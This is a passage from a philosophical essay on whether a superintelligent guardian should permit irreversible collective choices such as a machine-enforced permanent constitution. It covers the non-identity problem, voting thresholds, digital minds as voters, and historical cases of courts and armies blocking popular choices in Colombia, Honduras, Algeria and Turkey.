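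James Woodward rejects step 5. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right to equal treatment. Similarly, if Ada has a right to a say in how she is governed, D violates it, even though she owes her existence to D.

Parfit doubts that a person still has such a right if they are happy with what happened. He describes a man who wrote to *The Times* after a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and thought the politician's remark was outrageous. If someone had told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have replied that he waived that right.

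Ada doesn't have to reply in the same way. David Velleman argues that being glad to be born does not mean giving up one's birthright. Ada can consistently be glad to exist and angry that she can't vote. Parfit concedes that we can't assume everyone would waive such a right, so the right may support some objection. With billions of people under D, some would certainly refuse to waive it.

Critics also argue that the appeal to rights blames too many people. If it is wrong to bring a child into an existence in which others will violate its rights, then an enslaved couple does wrong by having a baby, which seems cruel to say. The same would be true of parents under D. A better version of the reply blames the people who set up or maintain the regime, not everyone who helps to bring a person into existence.

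### The citizen of 2300, whoever that is

Caspar Hare uses an ambiguity in ordinary speech. "The president" can mean a particular woman or whoever holds the office. Likewise, "the citizens of 2300" can mean Ada and her contemporaries or whoever is alive that year. Adopting D did not make Ada worse off, but it made the citizens of 2300, in the second sense, worse off, because different and freer people would otherwise have been alive then.

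Parfit considered this idea and thought it addressed a different question. A general who always ends up on the winning side shows skill if he wins his battles, but not if he switches sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, replacing one group of people with a happier one doesn't make anybody happier.

Rahul Kumar's version avoids the comparison. He asks which principles people in a given position could reasonably reject, based on what such people typically care about. Someone who ignores their reasons for rejecting a principle wrongs whoever turns out to occupy the position, even if that person is no worse off. We already treat many duties this way. Suppose a trustee steals a fund set up to pay for the education of a town's best student in 2300. The student who misses out would hardly accept the excuse that the theft changed the town's history so much that she would not have existed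 without it.

This reply suits politics better than parenthood, because constitutions give powers to roles, such as citizen, voter and judge, rather than to named individuals. One could go further and say that a people lasts for centuries while its members change. D would then make that people worse off in the ordinary sense, since the same people would have been freer without D. But the people that lost its freedom in 2300 would also be the people that voted it away in 2100. Opponents would have found a victim for D, but they would also have made D look like a promise that humanity had made to itself, which is how Grotius saw it.

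### A chain of parents and children

The non-identity problem does not arise for anyone who is already alive. If a hundred million people are born each year, about 1.8 billion people would be under 18 when D was founded. Most would have had no part in the vote, and many would live under D for seventy or eighty years. Because they would exist whatever the vote decided, they can claim that D makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

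Several philosophers try to derive duties to the distant future from such overlaps between generations. The founders owe it to today's children not to take away their self-rule. Those children will owe the same to their own children, and so on, so no generation needs to owe anything directly to people who may never exist. In *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, Gheaus and Meijers (2025) argue that this approach can justify more than Gosseries allows.

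In *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity*, Gosseries (2023) argues that an account of our duties is incomplete if it derives what we owe some people entirely from our duties to others. He compares it to a society with two racial groups in which people derive everything they owe one group from their duties to the other. The first group might be treated well, but none of the reasons for treating it well would concern its own members. He also asks how duties to one part of a population could determine how much to leave for all of it.

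The chain would also break if D had a delayed start. For example, founders could vote in 2100 for a constitution that takes effect in 2250. Today's children would lose nothing themselves, but they might object strongly on behalf of their grandchildren.

Gosseries prefers to separate justice from harm entirely, so that an unjust distribution of freedom between generations is wrong even if it harms nobody. Gheaus and Meijers reply that this has serious theoretical drawbacks, and Unruh points out that the non-identity problem partly returns. If harm still matters alongside justice, a policy that endangers people already alive is worse than one that endangers people in the distant future to the same degree, because only the first does harm as well as injustice. On that view, Ada's claim against D is weaker than the claim of a child who was alive in 2100.

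### Enforcement

Depletion ends once people have used up the resources. Later generations suffer the consequences, but nobody has to do anything more to them. D, by contrast, has to keep ruling. Whenever its machines stop a majority from changing the constitution, they act against people who already exist.

Suppose that most people in 2300 want to leave D, and the machines shut down their assembly. If the machines had not intervened, the same people, including Ada, would be alive, and they would be governing themselves. Step 1 is therefore false of the shutdown, although it is true of the vote in 2100. Ada can complain about the shutdown without wishing that anyone had never been born.

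Philosophers have made a similar argument about historical injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George Sher's view that failing to repair an old wrong can itself wrong people who would not have existed without that old wrong. For example, a government that refuses to protect a Black child's civil rights wrongs that child, even if her parents would never have met without slavery.

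In *Power and future people's freedom*, Beckman (2016) argues that greenhouse gas emissions do not dominate later generations, because being hurt by climate change is not the same as being subject to someone's capacity to interfere. He thinks constitutions can dominate later generations under certain conditions. A constitution that machines enforce against every later majority would be an especially clear case of such domination.

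The founders cannot simply blame the machines, because they designed them. Suppose they could have secretly programmed the machines to stand down in 2300. History would have run exactly as it did until then, so Ada would still have been born, and from that year she would have been free. The founders therefore made her worse off than she would have been under that version of D, and they would never have noticed any loss from choosing it. For the same reason, a guardian could not promise in 2100 to uphold D forever without planning to coerce people who would one day have good grounds to object.

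This reply does not apply to every choice that permanently closes off options. If people destroy all knowledge of how to do something, or settle a planet too far away to leave, no one has to restrain their descendants. The reply also barely applies to a regime that shapes its children so thoroughly that none of them ever tries to leave. Their upbringing may have wronged them, but the machines never have to stop them from leaving.

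### The same complaint against a guardian

A ban on D needs enforcement too. Suppose the guardian forbids D in 2100, and in 2300 a man called Ben and most of his contemporaries want it. Ben owes his existence to the ban, just as Ada, in the other history, owes hers to D, so he can't easily say that the ban made him worse off. But he can object to the guardian enforcing it in 2300, when the same people would exist either way and would have the constitution they wanted if the guardian stood aside. The enforcement reply therefore counts against both an unchangeable regime and an unchangeable veto.

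Counting the people frustrated by D and by a ban on it could even favour D. If 70 per cent of every generation want D, the ban frustrates 70 per cent of each generation and D frustrates only 30. But if the guardian allows a version of D that later majorities can repeal, Ben loses only the power to stop other people from changing their minds, whereas under D itself Ada loses the power to change her own government.

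Ada's complaint is therefore stronger in most cases, but Ben still has one, especially if his enemies will disarm only on permanent terms. He also never agreed to the guardian, and he can't remove it, just as Ada can't remove D.

### When nobody is left to object

Voluntary extinction is the extreme case. Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no more children, and the last people die comfortably of old age. No choice closes off more of the future, yet this one leaves nobody below a threshold and violates nobody's rights. There are no citizens of 2300 to object, and no regime coerces anyone. Few people think that a merely possible person has a right to be born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that an account based on the rights of future people may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to an empty one.

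James Lenman argued in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that, since humanity will die out eventually, it is hard to say from an impersonal point of view why it should last longer rather than shorter. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four possible objections to extinction: the happy people who would never be born, the loss of rational life and civilisation, the pain or early death of people now alive, and their distress. Like Kumar, she judges acts by what people could reasonably reject, and she concluded that only the last two objections count. If extinction were painless and everyone welcomed it, neither would apply.

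Johann Frick disagreed in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), arguing that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of capacities such as reasoning, art and moral understanding, and that valuing such a thing includes wanting it to survive. A person who loves a language wants it to live on, without necessarily wanting as many speakers as possible. Frick can therefore oppose extinction without claiming that we must create every happy person we can. Samuel Scheffler adds a reason that concerns living people. Much of what we do, from cancer research to writing novels, assumes others will come after us, so the last generation might find their lives emptier than they expected.

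Both are good reasons to hope that people would have children, but it is hard to see how either could justify a guardian in making them do so. To prevent voluntary extinction, a guardian would have to force people to become parents, which would be monstrous, or raise children itself from stored embryos. Using the embryos would mean creating people to satisfy a duty to protect human choices, after every human had chosen not to have children.

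Humanity is unlikely to agree unanimously to stop having children. If only one person in a million wanted children, a population of eight billion would still include 8,000 such people, which might be enough to continue the species. Unlike unanimous restraint, a vote to sterilise everybody would coerce those people, so a guardian should stop it. Even if everyone chose to have no children, the last girls born could change their minds for about forty years, and frozen embryos would extend that period. The guardian could preserve the means to start having children again, as it might for an endangered species, and let people decide whether to use them.

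### Freedom over time in a German court

The non-identity problem matters in practice for courts because they need someone with standing to sue. In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against a climate law that required a 55 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. The court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the judges found the law incompatible with fundamental rights because it lacked enough detail on reductions from 2031 onwards.

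Their reasoning had four main steps:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which the judges read as a duty to reach climate neutrality.
2. Warming depends on total emissions, so Germany can emit only a limited further amount. The judges relied on an expert estimate of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, most of which the law would have let the country use up by 2030.
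3. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly. If little of the budget remained after 2030, the state would have to restrict almost every kind of freedom, severely and at short notice.
4. The law therefore already endangered freedoms that people would want to use in the 2030s, and waiting until then to challenge it might be too late.

International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* notes that the court recognised rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" for the first time. One generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while sacrificing little itself and leave the next to make drastic sacrifices. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to correct the law. According to University College Cork, the new version took effect on 31 August 2021 and required an emissions cut of at least 65 per cent by 2030.

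The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) did not have to solve Parfit's problem, because it treated the complainants as defending their own future freedom. They included people living on German islands and near the coast, some of them minors. The court said that people not yet born have no individual rights they can assert under the constitution. Step 1 of the argument against Ada is false for a fifteen-year-old, who would exist whatever the climate law required. The court's reasoning is close to the reply from overlapping generations and shares its strengths and limits.

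A fifteen-year-old alive in 2100 could bring a similar complaint against D. Hers would be simpler than the one about emissions, because the judges in that case had to estimate how little room to act the climate law would have left people after 2030, whereas D would leave her with no political freedom from the first day. But the judges asked only for a fair spread of burdens over time, not for every option to stay open, so their order would not support a guardian that blocked every choice that burdened later people.

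On 22 September 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, so it covers the people whom the German court left without enforceable rights. Governments promised to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations, took note of a proposal for a special envoy to help carry out the declaration, and planned to review progress at the Assembly session that opens in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody can use it to sue on behalf of someone who has not been born.

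## How much agreement could authorise a choice that binds everyone

A guardian that permits irreversible choices, or only postpones them, has to decide how many people must want one. A bare majority of humanity seems too few to adopt constitution D forever, but requiring all eight billion people to agree would in practice ban it. Any threshold also assumes that nobody has manipulated the voters, and a superintelligence could manipulate them far better than any politician.

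### Why a bare majority is not enough

Majority rule has a good mathematical defence. The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule gives a member of a group the best chance of getting the result she wants if she can't know in advance which side of each question she will be on. He answered simple majority, and Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that no other rule does as well.

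If *s* of *n* members support a proposal, passing it satisfies *s* people and rejecting it satisfies *n* − *s*. Majority rule, which passes a proposal exactly when *s* is more than half of *n*, therefore satisfies the most people. In a group of five whose members are each as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, a member gets her way 69 per cent of the time under majority rule, 62.5 per cent if four must agree, and 53 per cent if all five must.

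This way of counting gives equal weight to a supporter's loss if the proposal fails and an opponent's loss if it passes. That is reasonable for a speed limit, which people can vote on again. But D can't be undone once adopted, whereas its supporters can try again if it is rejected. Suppose living under D against one's will is *w* times as bad as wanting D and going without it. If *s* now stands for the share of people in favour, adopting D does more good than harm only if *s* > *w*(1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

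| How much worse it is to be bound than refused | Share that must agree |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50 per cent |
| 3 times | 75 per cent |
| 9 times | 90 per cent |
| 99 times | 99 per cent |

If people can vote again after ten years and the typical opponent has fifty years to live, *w* might be 5, which gives a threshold of 83 per cent. Opponents who also care about their descendants over the next thousand years might set *w* at 100.

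Supporters of an irreversible decision can object that the effects of repeated refusals accumulate. If a vote is held every ten years and they lose five in a row, they have gone without the change for fifty years, as long as opponents would have lived under it. The argument for a higher threshold therefore depends on opinions changing between votes. If opinions never change, a high threshold lets a small group keep blocking the decision for everyone else.

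Rae's result also covers only choices between two options. *A re-interpretation of the normative foundations of majority*, a forum post about a paper by Mahendra Prasad, describes how majority preferences can form a cycle when there are three or more. Suppose a third of people rank constitution A above B above D, a third rank B above D above A, and a third rank D above A above B. Then two thirds prefer D to A, two thirds prefer B to D, and two thirds prefer A to B. If every constitution is reversible, people may cycle through them indefinitely, which is wasteful but not disastrous. But if D is irreversible and someone proposes it while they live under A, they will adopt it and have to stay there, although most of them would rather have B.

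Requiring the support of more than three quarters of voters prevents a series of votes from going in a circle through four constitutions. A voter with consistent preferences can favour at most three of the four steps, so at least one step will fall short of the threshold.

### The price of near-unanimity

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat choosing a voting rule as a problem of cost. In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine a person choosing a rule before she knows what the group will decide.

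One harm she expects comes from decisions that other people make against her wishes. If any single resident could order the city to repair his street at public expense, she would pay for many repairs she didn't want. The more people who have to agree, the less of this harm she expects. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, explains that she escapes it completely only if everyone must consent.

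The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people have to agree. If a proposal needs the support of only some members and one of them demands too much, the others can seek support from someone else. They can't do this when nearly everyone must agree, so each person has a reason to hold out for a better deal. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if this were the only cost, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

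Buchanan and Tullock expect that sum to be lowest under near-unanimity when a decision would change basic human or property rights, because the possible harm stays high under any weaker rule. A person may then prefer no collective decision at all. In their example, a town needs nearly all the neighbours to agree before it lets an owner use a plot in a new way.

The same reasoning applies to irreversible choices, because the harm grows with the time people must live with a decision. Suppose a bad decision harms an outvoted person by 1 unit a year for *H* years, and let *k* be the share of people who must agree. Assume that the expected harm is *H*(1 − *k*) and that the effort of reaching agreement is 1/(1 − *k*), which rises without limit as *k* approaches 100 per cent. The sum of the two is smallest when *k* = 1 − 1/√*H*.

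- If voters would repeal a bad law after four years, the best threshold is 50 per cent.
- If the decision lasts for the remaining fifty years of someone's life, it is 86 per cent.
- If it lasts 10,000 years and she cares about all of them, it is 99 per cent.

These curves are invented, and different ones would give different figures. But as long as the difficulty of reaching agreement doesn't change, a longer-lasting harm always raises the threshold.

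The threshold is still below unanimity because unanimity would be almost impossible to reach. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, they would all agree about once in 3,000 attempts. Some would refuse on principle, and others might refuse in the hope of a bribe. Fewer dissenters would need to refuse if they could move somewhere the choice didn't affect, but no such place exists when the choice affects the whole world.

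Even unanimity protects only people who have a vote, so Buchanan and Tullock's method does nothing for those born after D begins unless the voters happen to care about them.

### Votes that supporters can hold again

A high threshold makes an irreversible proposal less likely to pass in any one vote, but its supporters can keep bringing it back. Suppose it comes to a vote once a decade and has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, regardless of earlier results. The chance that it fails fifty votes in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. It therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of passing within 500 years, and is more likely than not to pass within 140.

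Because D is irreversible, its supporters need to win only one vote. A guardian that permits votes on D indefinitely therefore comes close to choosing it, even though D has only a 5% chance of passing in each decade.

To keep the chance of D passing within 500 years to 5 per cent, the guardian would have to set a threshold that gave D only about a 0.1 per cent chance in each vote. Even that would add up over a longer period. The guardian could limit the total permanently by making D harder to adopt after each refusal. If the first vote had a 5 per cent chance and each later vote had half the chance of the one before, the total would always stay below 10 per cent. But the first generation would then have a much better chance of adopting D than later ones, which have an equally good claim to decide.

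A better safeguard is to require several approvals in a row, ten years apart. The table shows the chance that D completes the series within 500 years. In the middle column, each vote has a 5 per cent chance of approval, regardless of the previous result. In the right-hand column, the chance is 5 per cent after a refusal and 60 per cent after an approval.

| Approvals needed in a row | Votes independent | Approval makes the next more likely |
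|---|---|---|
| One | 92 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Two | 11 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Three | 0.6 per cent | 57 per cent |

The approvals have to be consecutive. If any two approvals over the 500 years were enough, the chance of authorisation would be 72 per cent instead of 11, assuming the votes are independent.

The right-hand column is more realistic. Ten years after an approval, most of the voters will still be alive, and many will believe the same things for the same reasons. The winning campaign will also have gained money and prestige. A gap of thirty or forty years would help more because many voters would be new, though supporters would have raised some of them.

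Votes may also resemble one another because people's attitude to D is lasting but unknown. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that humanity is evenly divided, so that D has a 50 per cent chance of passing in every vote, and that otherwise it has no chance. Judged beforehand, each vote then carries a 5 per cent risk of approving D, but the risk over 500 years is only about 10 per cent. Requiring three approvals in a row hardly reduces that risk, because a divided humanity will eventually give them. Repeated votes are good at filtering out brief enthusiasm, but they don't filter out a lasting preference, even a mistaken one.

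### Quebec, Alberta and Brexit

Canada has faced this problem more than most countries. In 1980 Quebec's government asked voters for a mandate to negotiate a new arrangement with the rest of the country. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Referendum (1980)* says that nearly 60 per cent voted no, and that a yes vote would have led to a second referendum on the negotiated terms.

In 1995 Quebec's government asked voters whether the province should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership. According to Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty*, 2,362,648 people voted no and 2,308,360 voted yes, on a turnout of 93.5 per cent. If 27,145 no voters, about one in 172 people who cast a valid vote, had changed sides, yes would have won. Officials rejected 86,501 ballots, more than the margin of 54,288.

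*An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (Parliament of Canada, 2000), usually called the Clarity Act, sets the terms for any further attempt to secede. The House of Commons first decides whether the referendum question is clear. A question fails if it only seeks a mandate to negotiate or if it obscures the choice by mentioning a partnership with Canada, so both of Quebec's questions would probably have failed. After the vote, the House decides whether a "clear majority" wanted to leave, considering the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant. If it decides they did, governments may negotiate, but the province can leave only through a constitutional amendment.

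The Act sets no percentage. This lets the House consider unforeseen circumstances, but it also lets politicians who oppose secession decide what counts as enough after they have seen the result. A guardian with the same discretion could refuse D after any vote by calling the majority unclear. It should therefore announce its threshold in advance, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

Recent votes show that losing a referendum settles little. The separatist Parti Québécois promised another referendum and won Quebec's provincial election in October 2026, though without a majority of seats. Associated Press' *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election* (2026) quoted a political scientist who put support for independence at only about 30 per cent. The party's leader has since said that a referendum is not an immediate priority, according to Global News' *PQ leader says referendum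 not immediate priority* (2026).

Two weeks after Quebec's election, Albertans voted on whether to begin a legal process towards a binding referendum on separation. With 89 per cent of votes counted, about 75 per cent preferred to stay in Canada, according to CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026). One separatist leader declared that they had already won, and another called the vote "only the beginning" (Cournoyer, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, 2026). They have every right to campaign again, and an independent Alberta could in principle rejoin Canada, but the same persistence would be much more worrying if separation could never be undone.

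Support for a choice can fade after a narrow win, as it did in Britain after the 2016 Brexit referendum. *A change of heart* (Kellner, 2026) describes polling from ten years later in which only 29 per cent of voters think leaving was right and 58 per cent think it was wrong. People under 25, who were too young to vote in 2016, oppose Brexit by ten to one, while those aged 65 and over narrowly favour it. If leaving had been irreversible, a shrinking older majority would have bound young people who overwhelmingly oppose it.

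The regret has limits, though. Britons support rejoining the EU by 54 per cent to 32, but when pollsters mention that Britain might lose its old exemptions, 36 per cent support it and 45 per cent oppose it. In a survey for King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026), more people said it was right to hold the referendum (43 per cent) than said it was wrong (38 per cent).

A second vote ten years later might not have prevented the mistake, if Brexit was one. Kellner reports that in 2017 most Leave voters expected a stronger economy and less immigration, and that by 2024 most felt these hopes had not been met. They learned this because Britain left. If they had spent the decade waiting for a confirming vote, they would have had much less evidence to judge by.

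### Who counts as humanity

How much agreement a 90 per cent threshold requires depends on who is counted. About 2.4 billion of today's eight billion people are under 18. If only adults vote, 90 per cent of them is about five billion people, or 63 per cent of everyone alive.

Parents could vote for their children, but Rousseau would deny that they have the authority. The superintelligence could hold a second vote once today's children had grown up, but by then there would be new children, so no vote could include everyone who would have to live with the result. The superintelligence might predict what the absent people would choose, but they still would not have consented.

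Abstentions can make as much difference as age. In the 1998 survey on destroying the smallpox stocks, countries in favour made up 94 per cent of those that replied but only 39 per cent of WHO's members. For a permanent choice, the guardian should probably count silence as refusal, because people who didn't vote would have to live with D as long as those who did.

Adults who lack a vote today, including many prisoners, refugees and subjects of dictatorships, would be easier to include. A guardian could ask each of them privately, so that no government could answer for its people. Protecting a small nation would be harder. A people of 50 million is about 0.6 per cent of humanity, so a 99 per cent threshold could be met even if all of them were opposed. Giving each nation a veto would solve that, but someone would have to decide what counts as a nation, and every additional veto would bring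 back the holdouts that Buchanan and Tullock feared.

Digital minds would be the hardest voters to count. If computers could one day run minds with interests of their own, it would be unjust to deny all of them a say in a permanent constitution. But someone could copy such minds to win a vote. Suppose 40 per cent of eight billion humans want D. To reach a threshold of 90 per cent, its supporters would need 40 billion additional minds that agreed with them. To reach 99 per cent they would need 472 billion, which they might be able to create within hours if they had enough computers.

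Opponents could also copy themselves. If 99 per cent of humans wanted D, just over 800 million copies of opponents would keep support below 90 per cent.

The guardian could close the electoral roll before anyone proposed D, but this would exclude digital people created later for reasons unrelated to the vote. It could instead give each original mind one vote to divide among its copies. That seems fair when the copies are made, but much less fair fifty years later, when they may differ as much as siblings do. Neither rule is satisfactory, and a mistake in the rule could not be corrected after an irreversible choice.

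### One vote on everything

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has considered what a small group should do if it gained the power to steer the future. He agrees with critics that such a group must not impose its own values. He also rejects the seemingly democratic alternative of having humanity immediately settle every aspect of the future in one binding popular vote.

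His main reason is that no society should lock in the moral opinions of its own time. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so two thousand years ago. He would have the group end the immediate danger from AI first, then hand the larger question to a process that allows people to change their minds.

A higher voting threshold protects people alive today from one another, but it can't correct an error that nearly all of them share. If free Romans had voted on whether to keep slavery, 90 per cent might well have voted to keep it. Letting slaves vote would have helped, and so would a second vote a century later, but it took much longer than a century for most people to reject slavery.

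Soares assumes that moral opinions tend to improve if people stay free to revise them. A pessimist might expect those opinions to get worse, and would then have a reason to lock in today's values while they are still tolerable. People who care above all about preventing suffering have a related worry that an open future could include torture on an enormous scale. They might accept a permanent constitution that made torture impossible, even if it meant giving up much else.

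That is a serious argument for D, but its strength depends on how likely the torture is and whether a reversible ban could prevent it. Even if a vote showed that many people found the argument convincing, it could not give them authority over everyone born later. A guardian that permitted D would have to justify binding those later people by the danger itself.

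## What happened when courts and armies blocked a popular choice

Courts and armies have sometimes stopped voters from choosing something because they thought it would end free elections. They had far less power than a guardian would have, and the choices they blocked were rarely as final as constitution D. But their record is the closest thing to evidence about what happens when an institution blocks voters' choice to protect their ability to choose in the future.

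Much of the record concerns term limits, which require even a popular president to leave office after a fixed time. The law article *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* describes them as precommitments people make to restrict their own ability to keep a popular leader.

### Colombia stops a third term

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 and grew very popular by driving back the guerrillas who had fought the state for decades. The constitution allowed him one term. In 2004 Congress amended it to allow a second, and the Constitutional Court upheld the change because voters would still choose freely and other institutions could still check him. His supporters then proposed a referendum on a third term. His critics feared that after twelve years he would have helped choose nearly everyone who was supposed to restrain him.

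In February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run again. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judges found procedural faults by seven votes to two. According to the court's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010), the promoters had spent more than six times the legal limit and accepted single contributions almost thirty times the permitted size. The court also faulted a change to the proposal. Nearly 15 per cent of the electorate had backed a text that would have let Uribe return after a break, but a Senate committee rewrote it so that he could run again at once.

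The judges also held, by five votes to four, that a third term would replace the constitution with a different one, which only an assembly called to write a new constitution could do. Their argument is close to India's "basic structure" doctrine.

Uribe stepped down, although some reports had put his approval rating at 90 per cent. Voters elected his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who soon broke with him and negotiated with the guerrillas. In 2015 Congress restored the one-term limit.

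This is the best case for a protective veto, but unlike a guardian's ban on D, the court's ruling left Colombians a slow and risky but lawful way to get what it had refused them. Uribe chose not to try it. The judges agreed much more widely about the cheating than about the danger of a third term. Nobody knows whether a third term would have damaged Colombian democracy or whether Uribe would have left office in 2014.

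### Honduras and the clause nobody could amend

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single four-year term and prohibited amending that rule. Any official who tried to change it would lose his post and could not hold another for ten years.

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents feared that he wanted to stay in power, though he never said so. Courts ruled the vote illegal, but he continued with his plans. On 28 June soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica. Later that day Congress declared that he had broken the term-limit clause and replaced him with the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti.

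The Honduran Congress had no power to remove a president. David Landau, a law professor who advised the country's truth commission, writes in ConstitutionNet's *Honduras* that President Zelaya, Congress and the army all violated the constitution. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras for two years, foreign governments withdrew aid, and human rights abuses followed.

In late 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, again without legal authority, after they struck down a law on the police. In April 2015 the new chamber abolished the presidential term limit at the request of a former president and fifteen legislators from the ruling party. It held that the limit violated human rights, including voters' freedom to choose. Landau and Brian Sheppard argue in I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing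 Presidential Term Limits* that the judges used the standard tools of democratic defence to undermine democracy.

Many of the politicians who had cited the clause to justify expelling a president now welcomed its removal. The clause was supposed to be unamendable, but people who controlled the judges could get rid of it. President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017 after a disputed count. Four years later voters elected Zelaya's wife, Xiomara Castro.

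### How often courts stop a president

Colombia's court, which many lawyers admire, is a rare exception. Versteeg and colleagues looked for every case between 2000 and August 2018 in which a president's last permitted term ended, and found 234 in 106 countries. About a third of these presidents tried to stay in office, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. None openly ignored the constitution.

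| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and start counting again | 5 | 5 |
| Ask judges to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Versteeg and colleagues credit only Colombia's court with halting an attempt, although a regional court helped stop another in Guyana. Judges helped the president in about twelve of the successful attempts, or 30 per cent. Nicaragua's Supreme Court, for example, ruled in 2009 that the term limit would cause President Daniel Ortega's "political death". In the same year, Niger's court ruled against a referendum to extend Mamadou Tandja's presidency. He replaced the judges and held the referendum.

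Ordinary people did much better. Twelve of the fifteen failed attempts at amendment met unexpected resistance, mostly from the public. Protesters set fire to parliament buildings in Burkina Faso and Paraguay. In Malawi, an amendment fell three votes short in 2002, and a milder version soon failed as churches, students and business owners turned against it. Senegal's court let Abdoulaye Wade run again in 2012, but he lost the election.

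The figures probably understate what courts achieve, because a president who expects the judges to stop him may never try. They also come mostly from countries where democracy was weak and presidents could often choose the judges. Nobody could dismiss a guardian or appoint allies to it, so it would avoid the most common reasons courts fail. But if public resistance is the main thing that stops these presidents, a guardian that always stepped in might leave people with little practice at defending themselves.

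*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with limits that force them out only temporarily, because they can hope to return. People who want D might likewise accept a postponement more peacefully than a permanent ban.

### Algeria's cancelled election

Armies sometimes restore term limits that courts failed to protect. Niger's soldiers overthrew Tandja in February 2010, restored the two-term limit and allowed an election the next year. In 2023, however, the country's soldiers overthrew an elected president who had not overstayed his term.

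Algeria's army intervened with far worse results. The country had allowed opposition parties in 1989, after deadly riots. In the first round of a parliamentary election on 26 December 1991, the Islamic Salvation Front, which wanted a state based on Islamic law, won 188 of 430 seats with about 47 per cent of the valid votes. It needed 28 more seats for a majority, and the remaining 199 would be decided in a second round in January.

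The generals and many secular Algerians feared that the country's first free parliamentary election would be its last. One of the Front's leaders, Ali Belhadj, had openly rejected democracy as un-Islamic, although others in the party sounded more moderate. On 11 January 1992 President Chadli Bendjedid resigned under pressure from the army. The next day the High Security Council, which the constitution had created only to advise the president, cancelled the second round. The new rulers soon banned the Front and sent thousands of its supporters to camps in the Sahara.

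The civil war that followed lasted about ten years. Islamist groups murdered journalists and teachers and massacred whole villages, while the security forces tortured prisoners and made thousands of people disappear. Estimates of the dead range from about 44,000 to 200,000. A death toll of 150,000 would be roughly one Algerian in 170. The state of emergency lasted until 2011, and the generals remained powerful throughout.

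Defenders of the cancellation say that the Front would have set up a dictatorship, and they treat the later massacres as proof of how Islamists would have governed. The massacres are weak evidence for this, because the armed groups grew after the army had blocked the peaceful route to power and imprisoned many of the politicians. But critics of the cancellation can't prove that the Front would have accepted defeat at a later election.

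Neighbouring Tunisia shows how hard such forecasts are. The Islamist party Ennahda won the 2011 election and gave up office peacefully in early 2014. Kais Saied, an independent president who had taught constitutional law, suspended the elected parliament in 2021. A protector watching for threats to Tunisian democracy might well have watched Ennahda instead of Saied.

Even a brutal Islamist government in Algeria would probably not have been permanent, because later Algerians could have overthrown it. So the army helped start a terrible war by blocking a choice that, under the tests a guardian should use, was hard to reverse but not irreversible.

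### Turkey's army as protector of the constitution

Turkish officers long regarded themselves as protectors of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded in 1923. Their creed, Kemalism, has since lent its name to a proposal for AI. A 1961 law gave the armed forces a duty to protect the republic, and officers read it as permission to remove governments. The army forced out four elected ones:

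- In 1960 it overthrew Adnan Menderes, whose party had given a parliamentary commission sweeping powers to investigate the opposition and close newspapers. The new rulers had him and two ministers hanged.
- In 1971 it issued a memorandum that made Süleyman Demirel resign.
- In 1980, after political violence had killed thousands of people, the generals dissolved parliament, banned every party and detained hundreds of thousands.
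- In 1997 it pressed Necmettin Erbakan, the first Islamist prime minister, into resigning. The Constitutional Court banned his party the following year.

Some of these fears were reasonable. Menderes was cracking down on the opposition. The constitution that followed his overthrow gave Turks more rights and created a constitutional court. The generals also returned power to civilians after the coups of 1960 and 1980, which many armies never do.

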